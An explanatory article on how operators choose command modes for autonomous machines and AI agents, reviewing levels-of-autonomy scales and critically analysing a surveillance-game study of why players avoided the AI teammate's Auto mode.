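# Choosing how to command an AI teammate: waypoints, priorities or Auto, and what operators' use of a mode says about their understanding

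## Command modes and levels of autonomy: the basic ideas

A person who works with a partly autonomous machine can often choose how to command it. For example, an operator on a search mission with a drone can send it to one point on the map after another. Or the operator can tell it what to look for and in which area, and let it find its own route. Or the operator can let the drone choose both what to search for and where. Each of these is a *command mode*, a setting that fixes what kind of order the human gives and which decisions the machine makes. Engineers and psychologists have studied such choices since the 1970s, when the machines were remote-controlled undersea vehicles. People who use AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, now face the same choices.

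In *waypoint control*, the operator directs a vehicle by naming the points it must go to, one after another. *Auto mode* is at the other end of the range of autonomy, and in it the machine sets its own priorities or acts without asking. What "Auto" covers differs from system to system, so the label alone is not very informative. The drone's three modes are modeled on the Override, Priorities and Auto modes of a surveillance game described in *Model Cards for AI Teammates* by Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025).

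*Supervisory control* means overseeing a machine that does the work itself, and taking over or giving it new instructions when needed. The machine has its own sensors and computer and can manage alone for a while under limited conditions, whereas under plain remote control it moves only as the human moves it. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, distinguish the operator, who controls low-level actions such as a robot's motors, from the supervisor, who checks the situation against the mission's goals and may change the plan. They add that the boundary is loose. One person can move between the two roles within a single mission, often by changing the command mode.

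### Able to act alone, allowed to act alone

In everyday use, "autonomy" covers two things that a command mode keeps separate. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) calls them self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The paper's example is the early Mars rovers, which could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A large team of engineers micromanaged them because the consequences of a failure would have been so serious. The paper calls this under-reliance, and it calls the opposite error, giving a machine more freedom than it can competently handle, over-trust. NASA was not necessarily wrong, since leaving some capability unused may be reasonable when nobody can reach the machine to repair it.

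The same distinction has reappeared in work on AI agents. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate an agent separately on what it can do and what the organisation permits it to do. They compare it to an employee who is able to do a job but must still ask for approval first. Capability sets the upper limit on permission, which may be much lower depending on the risk, who will answer for mistakes, and whether anyone can undo them. For example, a programmer can reverse an agent's change to a code repository, but nobody can reverse a command that a chemical plant has already carried out.

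A command mode is a permission of this kind, which the operator can grant or withdraw during the work. When the operator switches the drone from Auto to waypoint control, the drone keeps all its abilities but stops using some of them.

The operator does not always choose the level of autonomy. In *adaptable* systems the human sets it, in *adaptive* systems the automation sets it, and in *mixed-initiative* systems they share the decision. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that adaptable systems have generally done better on workload, performance and user preference, though in a limited number of studies, and that operators can become too busy to change the level themselves. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), on AI in the workplace, points out that the person using an AI is not always the person who selected its level of autonomy. When an employer has imposed a mode, an employee's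 use of it is poor evidence of what the employee thinks of it.

### Ten steps and five roles

A *level of autonomy* is how much of a task the machine decides and does without human input. (Many authors use "level of automation" to mean much the same thing.) Most later scales derive from the ten-step scale in Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Most readers know the scale in a condensed form. At step 1 the human does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at step 2, a few at step 3, and a single suggestion at step 4. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at step 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a set time. From step 7 on, the computer acts without waiting for the human. It always reports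 afterwards at step 7, reports only on request at step 8, and reports only if its own rules call for it at step 9. At step 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) reduce the steps to five for AI agents and name each after the role left to the user. They treat autonomy as a design decision. A developer can use the same model, tools and computer to build an agent at any of the five levels. They illustrate this by showing how an agent at each level would handle the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

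| Level and user's role | Who plans and acts | The request at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on demand | The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports that the user has opened |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan, divide the tasks and work in parallel; the user can take over at any time | The agent reads the reports while the user analyses the data |
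| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences | The agent asks which parts of the literature to explore further |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | The agent asks for a password, or for a yes to the report format it has picked |
| 5. Observer | The agent makes all decisions; the user can read logs and press an emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis |

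The biggest change for the user comes between collaborator and consultant. A collaborator can take over the agent's work, while a consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may not be able to take control directly. The drone in Auto mode is therefore hard to classify, because it chooses its own targets, as an agent at level 4 or 5 would, yet its operator can take back control at any moment with one order, as a collaborator could.

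The scheme has spread quickly. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces such scales back to the undersea work and adopts the five roles as its measure of autonomy. The role names are easy to confuse with those of another scheme, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) prints beside them. That scheme names the AI's role, with "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues instead name the user's role, and they put "collaborator" at level 2 and "consultant" at level 3. Zheng and colleagues make a more substantial criticism, that the five roles come with no procedure for judging what an agent can do or what harm might follow from a given level.

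Some researchers would give up levels of autonomy altogether. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon the debate over how to define them. Bradshaw and colleagues agree with the board. A mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and each can have its own division of labour between human and machine. It is not always clear which of two arrangements is the "higher" level. The National Academies review also includes a reply from two human factors researchers, David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who argue that levels can change from moment to moment and that they offer a systematic way to study how automation affects the people who work with it.

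The critics have the stronger case on one practical point about command modes. An operator who sets search priorities still chooses the area but leaves the choice of route to the AI. "Medium autonomy" is an accurate label for this, but it doesn't specify which decision the AI now makes, and that is what matters to the operator.

### What the operator has to do and know

Handing over a decision saves operators effort but can also leave them knowing less. *Workload* is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate such things as effort and frustration. Hussein and Abbass report that performance suffers when workload is too high or too low. An overloaded operator cannot attend to all the available information, while an underloaded one becomes an onlooker who is poorly prepared to step in when the machine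 fails.

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. Endsley, whose definition Hussein and Abbass use, divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting them into the near future. A drone operator might see the aircraft's position and battery reading, realise that it has flown too far for its remaining charge, and foresee that it will not get home. Experimenters test situation awareness by pausing a simulation and questioning the operator about what is happening in it. This method works only in simulation, because a real mission cannot be paused.

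The advantages and disadvantages of each mode come largely from the trade-off between these two quantities. A person who places every waypoint knows where the drone is going but must pay constant attention. Stating only a goal takes less work, but the National Academies committee warns that an operator who commands this way may lose track of the situation and miss the moment to intervene. Reliability can make this worse. The better a machine works, the more its supervisor turns to other tasks, which is often the reason for having the machine, and the less likely the supervisor is to have the necessary information when something does go wrong. Comparing the modes only when nothing fails will therefore make Auto look better than it is.

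A *mental model* is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, define mental models more fully as the mechanisms by which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. An operator may have one of these abilities without another, for example by correctly predicting that the drone will turn north without knowing why. *Familiarization* is anything that acquaints an operator with an AI teammate before the mission, such as a document or a practice round, in an attempt to build a mental model. *Mode confusion* is one way the model can fail, in which the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in or what that mode will do.

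Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people do and say. Rouse and Morris warn against inferring too much. An investigator can assume a model and adjust it until it reproduces a person's performance, but still not have found the model that the person uses. The warning applies even more strongly to a record of which buttons somebody pressed.

### Use, misuse, disuse, and four reasons to leave a mode alone

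The standard vocabulary for such records comes from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. *Use* is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on automation when one should not. *Disuse* is leaving a function unused when it would help, and frequent false alarms are a common cause. *Abuse* is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can lead to both misuse and disuse by operators.

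Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give an example of each of the two operator errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See also note that reliance is often a matter of degree, because automation can have many modes. An operator who avoids Auto and sets priorities still relies on the drone to plan its path.

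When people can choose among modes, researchers can ask which mode serves the team best and what a person's choice shows about their understanding of the machine. On the second question, Bowers and colleagues concluded from interviews with the people who played their game that participants avoided Auto mode if they did not understand it. That explanation is believable, but there are at least three competing ones.

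An operator may never use Auto because she doesn't understand it. She can't predict what the drone would do, and a mission is a bad place to find out. If that is the reason, an explanation or a safe practice round should change her behaviour.

Or she may understand it but not trust it. By trust, Lee and See mean a person's attitude that someone or something will further her aims when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Someone can know exactly how a drone selects its targets and still expect the result to be poor. More explanation would do little to increase her trust, but a run of good performance might help more.

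She may also trust the drone but trust herself more. Lee and See list self-confidence among the influences on reliance other than trust, and experiments with operators of a simulated plant have examined the two together. If she chooses by comparing her trust in the drone with her confidence in herself, her choice could change because her own skill had changed, even if her opinion of the drone stayed the same.

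Finally, she may have judged correctly that Auto does not suit the task. If Auto sends the drone to the nearest target but the mission requires watching one distant target, waypoint control is the right choice, and avoiding Auto is a sign that she understands it well. This is not disuse by Parasuraman and Riley's definitions.

These four operators look the same in a log of time spent in each mode. So might a fifth, who wanted Auto but was too busy to switch it on. Lee and See mention lack of time as an obstacle to using automation, along with the effort of engaging it, which can outweigh the benefit. Heavy use of a mode is not reliable evidence of understanding either. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance when a complete understanding is impractical, so people will sometimes use a mode heavily and understand little of it. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to ask operators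 what the machine would do next, measure their trust and self-confidence separately, and find out whether the neglected mode would have helped.

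## A surveillance game with three ways to command an AI aircraft

The claim that people avoid Auto mode when they do not understand it comes from a study published in May 2025 by Bowers and colleagues, four researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They used a game to examine how people get to know an AI teammate before a mission. The game imitates intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, the work of finding out what is in an area and how dangerous it is. A human and an AI agent each fly an aircraft over a map with unknown targets. They have four minutes to identify each target as neutral or hostile, and to identify the hostile targets' weapons.

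Each aircraft can identify targets safely, using a long-range sensor that works from beyond the reach of any weapon. To identify a weapon, the aircraft has to fly within the weapon's range and use a second, short-range sensor. Each aircraft starts with 10 health points and loses some when a weapon hits it. The researchers made the agent's aircraft tougher than the human's, so the human has good reason to look for targets and leave the weapons to the agent.

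Sixty students and faculty members each played four rounds. All had some experience with video games, and 55 said they played, or had played in the past, for more than five hours a week. They were therefore used to steering things on a screen under time pressure, but not to surveillance missions, and they lost only points when they made a mistake.

### Who decides what in each mode

The agent follows fixed rules and does not learn. Its basic rule is to fly to the nearest valid target, and two settings determine which targets are valid. The *search type* is either targets only, or targets and weapons. The *search area* is either the whole map or one of its four quadrants. The modes differ in who controls these settings and in whether the agent uses them.

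In Override, the human has waypoint control and can send the agent to a point on the map or tell it to hold its position. The agent's own path planning is off, so it goes only where the human sends it.

In Priorities mode, the player chooses the search type and area, and the agent finds its own route between targets within those limits. The player might tell it to look for targets and weapons in the south-east, then attend to something else.

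In Auto, the agent chooses both settings for itself and updates them periodically. It works in three steps:

1. It calculates a risk level from its own remaining health and the number of hostile targets nearby, and uses this to decide whether to look for weapons as well as targets.
2. It counts the unknown targets in each quadrant. If the fullest quadrant has at least seven more than the next fullest, the agent gives that quadrant priority. Otherwise it favours none of them.
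3. It flies to the nearest target that fits the two settings.

Suppose the quadrants hold 18, 12, 9 and 8 unknown targets. The gap between the top two is six, so the agent heads for whatever is nearest. Then the human identifies one target in the second quadrant, leaving 11 there and widening the gap to seven. At its next update, the agent will turn towards the first quadrant. In Auto, then, the human's own flying can redirect the agent without an order. The rule stops applying late in a round, when fewer than seven unknown targets remain and no quadrant can lead by seven.

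Auto may look the same as Priorities for much of a round. If no quadrant stands out and the risk level allows a search for weapons, the agent flies exactly as it would in Priorities if the human had chosen the whole map and both kinds of search. The difference is that the agent can change these settings itself in Auto, while the human controls them in Priorities.

Each order sets the agent's mode, so players do not have to pick one first. A waypoint or hold command puts the agent into Override, choosing a search type or area puts it into Priorities, and a separate command puts it into Auto. Players can give any of these commands at any time, so they may change modes many times while thinking only about where the agent should go.

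### Damage against time

The scoring rules reward both caution and speed.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifying a target | +10 |
| Identifying a weapon | +5 |
| Each health point the human has left at the end | +70 |
| Each second left when the team finishes early | +15 |
| Loss of the human's aircraft | −400 |
| Loss of the agent's aircraft | −300 |

A cautious team can expect about 1,300 points. Identifying every target earns 600, which at 10 points each implies 60 targets, and keeping the human's aircraft undamaged earns another 700. The team can do both if the human stays out of range of every weapon and leaves the dangerous work to the agent. Any weapons the agent identifies add a little more. Damage to the agent doesn't lower the score unless it loses its aircraft, because the health bonus counts only the human's health.

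To do much better, a team has to finish early, and it earns the time bonus only if it has identified every target and every weapon. The agent cannot identify all the weapons alone in four minutes, so the human has to identify some of them and will probably take damage doing so.

A team loses 70 points for each health point the human loses and gains 15 for each second saved, so it must finish about 4.7 seconds early to make up for each lost health point. Three lost health points take 14 seconds to make up, and six take 28. If a player loses three health points and finishes 20 seconds early, the team scores 600 for targets, 490 for health and 300 for time, leaving weapons aside. The total is 1,390, which is 90 more than the cautious score. If the same player finishes only 10 seconds early, the total is 1,240, which is 60 less than the cautious score. Weapons hardly change these totals, since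 each is worth only as much as a third of a second saved.

The break-even figure understates the risk, because a team that misses even one weapon gets no time bonus and still loses points for damage. Expecting to lose four health points (280 points) to try to finish 40 seconds early (600 points) is worthwhile only if the attempt succeeds at least 47% of the time. The fastest finish Bowers and colleagues saw was 84 seconds early, which earned a bonus of 1,260 points. Some of the top players collected large bonuses for both health and time, but many others lost more through damage than they gained by finishing early. Finishing early and taking damage were each associated with higher frustration ratings.

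Players still had a financial reason to gamble, because the researchers paid the top fifth of participants 25% extra and a cautious score of 1,300 was only about average. The amount of risk a player accepted could therefore raise or lower the score by hundreds of points, whichever mode the agent was in.

### What the players did

Priorities was by far the most popular mode. Each of the three groups of participants used it for more than 70% of their total round time, although the groups had received different introductions to the agent and used the remaining time differently.

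Participants varied widely around this average. Some sent the agent no commands in four rounds, while others steered it directly with waypoints. Seven of the 60, whom Bowers and colleagues describe as micromanagers, did this so much that they neglected their own aircraft. These seven often became overwhelmed and took heavy damage, and some failed the round.

The researchers measured the percentage of time the agent spent in each mode, which is not quite the same as how much a player relied on that mode. A player who uses Override four times in a round, for ten seconds each time, to send the agent to an awkward corner of the map has spent only 17% of the round in Override. Those four orders could still have been the most important ones of the round. Priorities, by contrast, keeps accumulating time while the player is busy with something else.

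### Attention and precision

Waypoints give the player the most exact control. The player can hold the agent just outside a weapon's range, or send it to an isolated target that the nearest-target rule would leave until last. Players can't give orders like these in the other two modes.

Commanding the agent by waypoint takes a steady stream of clicks. If the agent identifies half of the 60 targets and each one needs its own waypoint, the human must give an order every eight seconds for four minutes. The human also steers the other aircraft by clicking on the map, so the remaining 30 targets raise the rate to one click every four seconds. The actual rate should be lower, since a well-placed waypoint can take an aircraft past several targets. But each order to the agent also requires the player to look at it, decide where it should go next and then find their own aircraft again. The micromanagers'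 trouble was with their own aircraft, which the AI did not fly.

Giving a Priorities order takes about as much effort as setting a waypoint, but the order lasts much longer. The human no longer chooses the route or the next target. The order is also coarse, because it can cover only a single quadrant or the whole map.

Auto needs no orders, but a player who wants to avoid searching the same area twice still has to watch where the agent is going. In Auto, the agent can change direction for reasons that are not visible on the map. A player who doesn't mind some duplication can ignore the agent.

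These drawbacks are mostly inferred from the game's rules. Bowers and colleagues gave the NASA TLX workload questionnaire only once, after the last round. Most players had used more than one mode by then, so their ratings cannot show how demanding each mode was.

An experiment that did assign people to different kinds of command supports part of it. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) had people in virtual reality herd a flock of 25 simulated animals into a pen with the help of a robot "sheepdog". Each participant steered the robot continuously with a joystick in one condition and pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" or "stop" in the other. After each button press, the robot worked out its own path until the next command. For "drive", for instance, it kept recalculating a position on the side of the flock away from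 the pen and moving there. Participants performed better and perceived a lower workload with the button commands.

These commands resemble Priorities, since the human says what to do and the robot works out how. The herders had only one robot to look after, whereas a player in the surveillance game also had an aircraft to fly, so direct steering should be an even greater burden in the game. The comparison does not extend to Auto, because the robot never decided for itself when to flank and when to drive.

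Bowers and colleagues do not know why people micromanage when it works so badly. They suggest that future work look for a link with personality, and at whether the relevant traits are common among people who choose high-stakes careers. Working with an AI may also bring out the habit. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people made significantly more control movements when their team included an AI than when all their teammates were human, and the extra movements were associated with worse team performance. The researchers think that people were trying to make up for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings. The seven micromanagers may have been doing the same, but the surveillance game had no all-human teams to compare them with.

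### The pull of the middle mode

Priorities was popular partly because it suited the plan most players preferred, which was to divide the map in half, with the human searching one side and the agent the other. The agent accepts only one quadrant at a time, so this plan takes two orders, one for each quadrant on the agent's side. In Auto the agent might stray into the human's half at any time, and with waypoints the player would have to guide it around its own half target by target. Fewer players had the two aircraft search side by side, and they tended to score low.

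The scoring rules gave players another reason to choose the settings themselves. Auto considers the agent's health when deciding whether to look for weapons, but health does not affect the score as long as the agent survives. A player trying to maximize points may therefore want the agent to keep identifying weapons after Auto would have stopped, and can order this in Priorities. Bowers and colleagues do not report how often Auto's choice would have differed from the highest-scoring one. If it often did, some of the players who avoided Auto understood the game very well.

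People may also like having some control. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, paired people with an AI in a cooking game that involves filling pots with onions, plating the soup and delivering it. They trained an AI whose behaviour people could adjust by encouraging or discouraging each of these jobs, much as a player in Priorities tells the aircraft what to look for. Participants found their AI partners more effective and more enjoyable when they could control them this way. A mode can be popular for this reason even if it doesn't improve the score.

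Surveys of what people want from AI point in the same direction. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which asked about everyday life and work, found a recurring preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does large parts of a task and the human keeps authority over the important decisions. It distinguishes how much of the work the AI does from how much it directs the activity. Priorities mode also separates the two, because the agent does all of its own flying but the human directs the search. Risk seems to strengthen the preference. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, people wanted more involvement in tasks they judged riskier, and they ranked a fully autonomous robot last for high-risk tasks. These are stated preferences, though, and people might act differently under a four-minute time limit.

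A more mundane explanation is that the agent may have been in Priorities from the start. Bowers and colleagues do not report which mode a round begins in, and the README for gt-cec's *MAISR*, the game's code that the researchers share on GitHub, does not specify it either. The README describes an agent that flies to the nearest eligible target within limits that the human sets with buttons, which sounds more like Priorities than Auto. This is weak evidence, because the README's suggested settings of 30 targets and two minutes are half those of the study, so the researchers had changed at least some of the game by the time people played it.

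How to read the 70% figure depends on which mode rounds began in. If they began in Auto, players had to leave it on purpose, so their time in Priorities is good evidence of what they wanted. Anyone who never sent a command would have spent all four rounds in Auto. If rounds began in Priorities, those people would count as using it the whole time, although they never chose it. Six such people among the 60 would add 10 percentage points to the average share. The researchers have published their data and code, so someone could settle the question by counting only the time after each player's first command.

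### No significant effect on the score

Bowers and colleagues report that the level of control did not significantly affect the team's score. They give no effect size or margin of error, so a rough estimate of the smallest effect a study of 60 people could have detected would be useful.

The standard deviations of the round scores in the three groups were 236, 140 and 253 points, or about 215 overall. Suppose that players' scores vary by that amount, and that a researcher compares the 30 who controlled the agent most closely with the 30 who controlled it least. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

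215 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 56 points.

The true difference would have to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or roughly 155 points, for the study to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That is worth more than two health points, or about ten seconds of the time bonus. A true difference of 70 points, the value of one health point, would be significant only about a quarter of the time. The study could therefore have missed an effect that serious players would care about.

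The exact figures depend on the analysis. Averaging each person's four rounds would remove some chance variation and make smaller effects detectable. But most players spent most of their time in the same mode, which leaves little variation in level of control to compare.

This also explains how the micromanagers could do badly without producing a significant result. There were only seven of them, so by the same calculation they would have had to score about 240 points below the other 53 players for a comparison to detect the difference reliably. Losing the aircraft in one round forfeits 700 points for health and adds a 400-point penalty, which lowers a player's four-round average by 275. But not all seven failed a round, and a test of the level of control in general would group them with people who used waypoints sparingly and well.

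Even a larger study of this kind would not show how a mode affects performance, because the players chose their own modes. Someone who is quick with a mouse may do well with waypoints, and someone who finds two aircraft too much to manage may do well by leaving the agent alone. If everyone picks the mode that suits them, the modes will produce similar scores even though each person would do worse in a different one. To measure a mode's effect, researchers would have to assign players to modes at random.

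The result does make very large differences unlikely, because if leaving the agent to itself had regularly raised or lowered a team's score by several hundred points, the effect would probably have been visible even in a group of this size. The researchers had also designed the game to have no obvious best strategy, so similar scores are partly what they intended. Other changes to such a team can affect its performance. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor* includes the thesis abstract of one of the game's four researchers, which describes a later surveillance experiment in which teams did better when the AI gave more information about what it was doing.

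Avoiding Auto counts as disuse only if it would have helped the players who avoided it, and the scores don't show that it would have. These players may have misunderstood Auto, as some of them said in interviews, and still have lost nothing by not using it.

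## Who used Auto in the surveillance game, and why

The claim about avoiding Auto is a by-product of a study that compared ways of introducing people to an AI teammate. Bowers and colleagues divided their 60 participants into three groups of 20, balanced for factors such as gaming experience, experience with AI, and general trust in technology. Everyone heard the same briefing on the game and its commands.

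The document group then read six pages about how the agent plans its path, how it makes decisions, and what it does better or worse than the human. The researchers took the idea for the document from *model cards*, short documents that developers publish to describe a machine learning model. Instead of reading, the practice group played a training round alongside the agent, with nothing at stake, and could try any command. The control group learned only how to command the agent and that it would help search for targets.

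The document and control groups also had a training round but flew it alone, so people in the document group first encountered the agent in a round that counted. No group had both the document and practice with the agent, so the study can't show whether the document would have affected people differently if they had already seen the agent fly.

### Time spent in Auto

All three groups favoured Priorities, but they split the rest of their time differently. The practice group used Auto more than the others, especially in rounds 1 and 2 (p = 0.014). The document group used Auto less (p = 0.025) and spent more time steering the agent by waypoint in Override (p = 0.031). The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the introductions had no effect. In rounds 3 and 4, these two groups used Auto less and the other two modes more. The change was clearest in the practice group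 (p = 0.05), while the control group's habits stayed the same.

Bowers and colleagues report the two Auto results as F(1,3) = 3.97 and F(1,3) = 4.59, but the degrees of freedom (the numbers in brackets) are very probably a misprint rather than an error in the analysis. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and its degrees of freedom depend on the number of groups and people. Three groups and 60 people give F(2,57). With the printed degrees of freedom, the p-values would be 0.14 and 0.12, and neither result would be significant. With the correct ones, they are 0.024 and 0.014, almost exactly what the researchers report.

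A more serious limitation is that these tests only show that the three groups are unlikely to be all alike. To find out which groups differ, researchers normally compare them in pairs, but Bowers and colleagues report no such comparisons. The safest reading is that the practice group used Auto more than the document group, since those two were furthest apart, but it is less certain whether the control group differed from either.

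The researchers also ran many tests, reporting 15 p-values. If there were no real differences, we would expect fewer than one to be 0.05 or lower. Nine are, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole set. But a strict correction for 15 tests would require a p-value below 0.0033, and none of the results about modes meets that standard. They are worth taking seriously, but somebody should repeat the study before anyone relies on them.

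### What players said about Auto

After the last round, the researchers interviewed everyone about their strategy. Six people in the document and control groups said they had hesitated to use Auto because they did not understand it and did not want to risk experimenting with it in the main rounds. Eight people in the practice group said Auto was effective, compared with two in the other groups. Many in the practice group had used their training round to try it.

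This is reasonable evidence that some people avoid a mode because they don't understand it. The six gave this as their own reason, and the group that had a safe chance to try Auto went on to use it more. But the six were only 15% of the 40 people in those two groups. If each of them would otherwise have spent 20% of the time in Auto, the average for the 40 would have been only three percentage points higher. Others may have felt the same and not mentioned it. The interviews also came after four rounds, so people had to reconstruct why they hadn't used Auto in the first one, and "I didn't understand it" is an easy answer to give.

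The six cited both a lack of understanding and a reluctance to experiment, and the reluctance may have mattered as much. People in the practice group did not understand Auto before they tried it either. They tried it because they risked nothing by doing so, and whatever understanding they had came afterwards. So use may partly cause understanding, in which case a person's early use of a mode is better evidence of how much they risk by experimenting than of what they know.

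The document group, who had read an account of Auto's decision rules, used Auto least, which is harder to reconcile with the researchers' explanation. If people avoided Auto mainly because they didn't understand it, the control group should have used it least, since nobody had described it to them in any detail.

### What the quiz measured

After the fourth round, participants took a three-question quiz that directly tested their understanding of what the agent would do in particular situations.

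| | Control | Document | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 3 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Will it choose a distant cluster or a single nearby target? | 45% correct | 60% | 47% |
| Will it detour to nearby targets on the way to a quadrant it has been sent to? | 75% | 80% | 89% |
| Will it favour a quadrant with six more targets than the others? | 30% | 45% | 47% |

The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.37). The last question is the most relevant because it concerns a rule that the agent follows only in Auto. The document and practice groups did almost equally well on it, with nine correct answers each if, as the percentages imply, 19 people in the practice group took the quiz. These two groups differed most in their use of Auto but showed about the same knowledge of how it works.

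That seems to count against the idea that use reflects understanding, but the quiz is too weak to settle the matter. With three questions and about 20 people in a group, the study could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it was at least roughly 0.7 of a question. On the last question alone, the true gap between the document and practice groups could be as much as 30 percentage points in either direction. The scores may also reflect guessing. The question about the cluster offered two answers, and if the others did too, someone guessing at random would average 1.50, exactly what the control group scored.

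The last question also penalises partial knowledge. The correct answer is no, because Auto's threshold is seven. Someone who has noticed that the agent tends to head for crowded quadrants, but doesn't know the threshold, will say yes and be marked wrong, even though a person who never noticed this tendency may say no and be marked right. The question tests whether people remember the threshold, which they hardly need to know to use Auto sensibly.

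The quiz was also given too late to test whether understanding affected the early choices. The groups differed most in rounds 1 and 2, but they took the quiz after round 4, when the control group too had watched the agent for up to 16 minutes. The researchers would have had to test understanding before round 1.

The interviews give a better idea of what each group had learned. Eight people in the document group repeatedly explained the agent's actions by its internal processes, compared with four in the other groups. The practice group mostly talked about the agent's behaviour, with 15 people doing so, compared with 11 in the control group and eight in the document group. Four people in the control group regarded the agent as a black box, as did one in each of the other groups. Knowing what the agent tends to do, without knowing why, may be enough to make someone comfortable with Auto. Eight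 people in the document group said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read.

Eight people called Auto effective, which Bowers and colleagues treat as evidence that the practice group understood it better. But this is an opinion about Auto's results, and a person can form it after watching one good round and still be wrong about what the agent will do next.

People can also be wrong without feeling any doubt. In the document and practice groups, participants with AI or machine learning experience scored lower on the quiz than those without (1.45 against 2.11), but in the control group they scored higher (1.69 against 1.14). The researchers call this a weak trend and suggest that the experienced participants brought expectations that did not fit this agent. Participants without such experience also had misconceptions, for example that every machine learning system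 keeps learning while it works. This agent does not, but a player who thought it did would have a reason to leave it in Auto to improve.

### Good reasons to leave Auto alone

Twenty-three players valued knowing how the agent made decisions, particularly how it planned its path and chose targets, because this let them anticipate its actions and use commands to fit it into their own plan. Thirteen valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses, above all that it could cope with weapons better than they could. Nine of those 13 were in the document group.

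Most players thought the two formulas Auto uses to set its priorities were too complex to be useful during the game. Only these formulas distinguish Auto from Priorities, so the document's readers learned a good deal about the agent in general but little about Auto that they could use.

The things players did learn about the agent gave them reasons to choose other modes. According to Bowers and colleagues, players who knew about the agent's toughness ordered it to identify weapons and used quadrant and waypoint commands to guide it along a more efficient route. Each of these orders takes the agent out of Auto. Players who understood the agent well enough to plan for it would therefore spend less time in Auto, whether or not they also understood Auto.

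The decline in later rounds supports this. The document and practice groups used Auto less in rounds 3 and 4 than in rounds 1 and 2, but it's hard to believe that they understood it less. It's more likely that they had found a better option. The practice group may also have finished experimenting, or have seen Auto do something they disliked, which could lower their trust in it even as their understanding grew. The control group's use of Auto did not increase with two more rounds of experience.

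To separate these explanations, the researchers could have asked players soon after a mode switch why they had switched and what they expected the agent to do.

### When understanding and use come apart

Researchers have done something close to this in driving experiments. Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, put 45 drivers in a simulator and told them to switch on an automated driving system whenever it was safe and appropriate. One third received only a brief description of what the system could do, one third read an owner's manual, and one third took a course with video clips, feedback and a memorised procedure. Each driver then faced five situations, two safe for automation and three unsafe because of potholes, debris or glare. After each situation, the researchers asked drivers to explain their decision.

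In the safe situations, the untrained drivers switched the automation on in 27 of 30 drives, as often as the drivers who had taken the course and slightly more often than those who had read the manual (24 of 30). The untrained drivers knew little about the system's limits, and they switched it on significantly more often than either trained group in the unsafe situations, where using it was misuse.

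The instructions probably account for some of the contrast with the surveillance game. Merriman's drivers had to decide about the automation every time, and they knew they were supposed to use it when they could. A player in the game could ignore Auto for four rounds without deciding to. Not understanding a mode may lead to disuse when people have to seek it out, and to misuse when the system offers it with a chime and a countdown.

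The two trained groups made about the same number of correct decisions, but for different reasons. In one of the safe situations, 13 drivers who had taken the course mentioned that the weather was suitable, compared with four who had read the manual. The manual group also found the task more mentally demanding. Someone who looked only at when the drivers pressed the button would have concluded that the two groups understood the system equally well. Merriman and colleagues asked drivers for their reasons because earlier researchers had often inferred mental models from behaviour without checking.

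Practice does not always make people use automation more. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of introducing 36 middle-aged and older drivers to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and lane keeping assistance, which helps with steering. Each driver read extracts from owners' manuals, studied a short illustrated guide or practised in a simulator. Within a week, they all drove a real car for about 37 minutes, mostly on highways.

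Drivers who had studied the guide switched on the two functions 1.45 and 1.40 times as often as those who had read the manuals. The simulator group switched them on only about 1.1 times as often as the manual group, a difference that was not significant. In the surveillance game, though, practice went with more use of Auto. What people see during practice probably matters more than the practice itself. The simulator scenarios all showed the automation reaching its limits, for example by missing a motorcycle or losing the lane in fog, whereas players of the surveillance game could watch Auto working normally.

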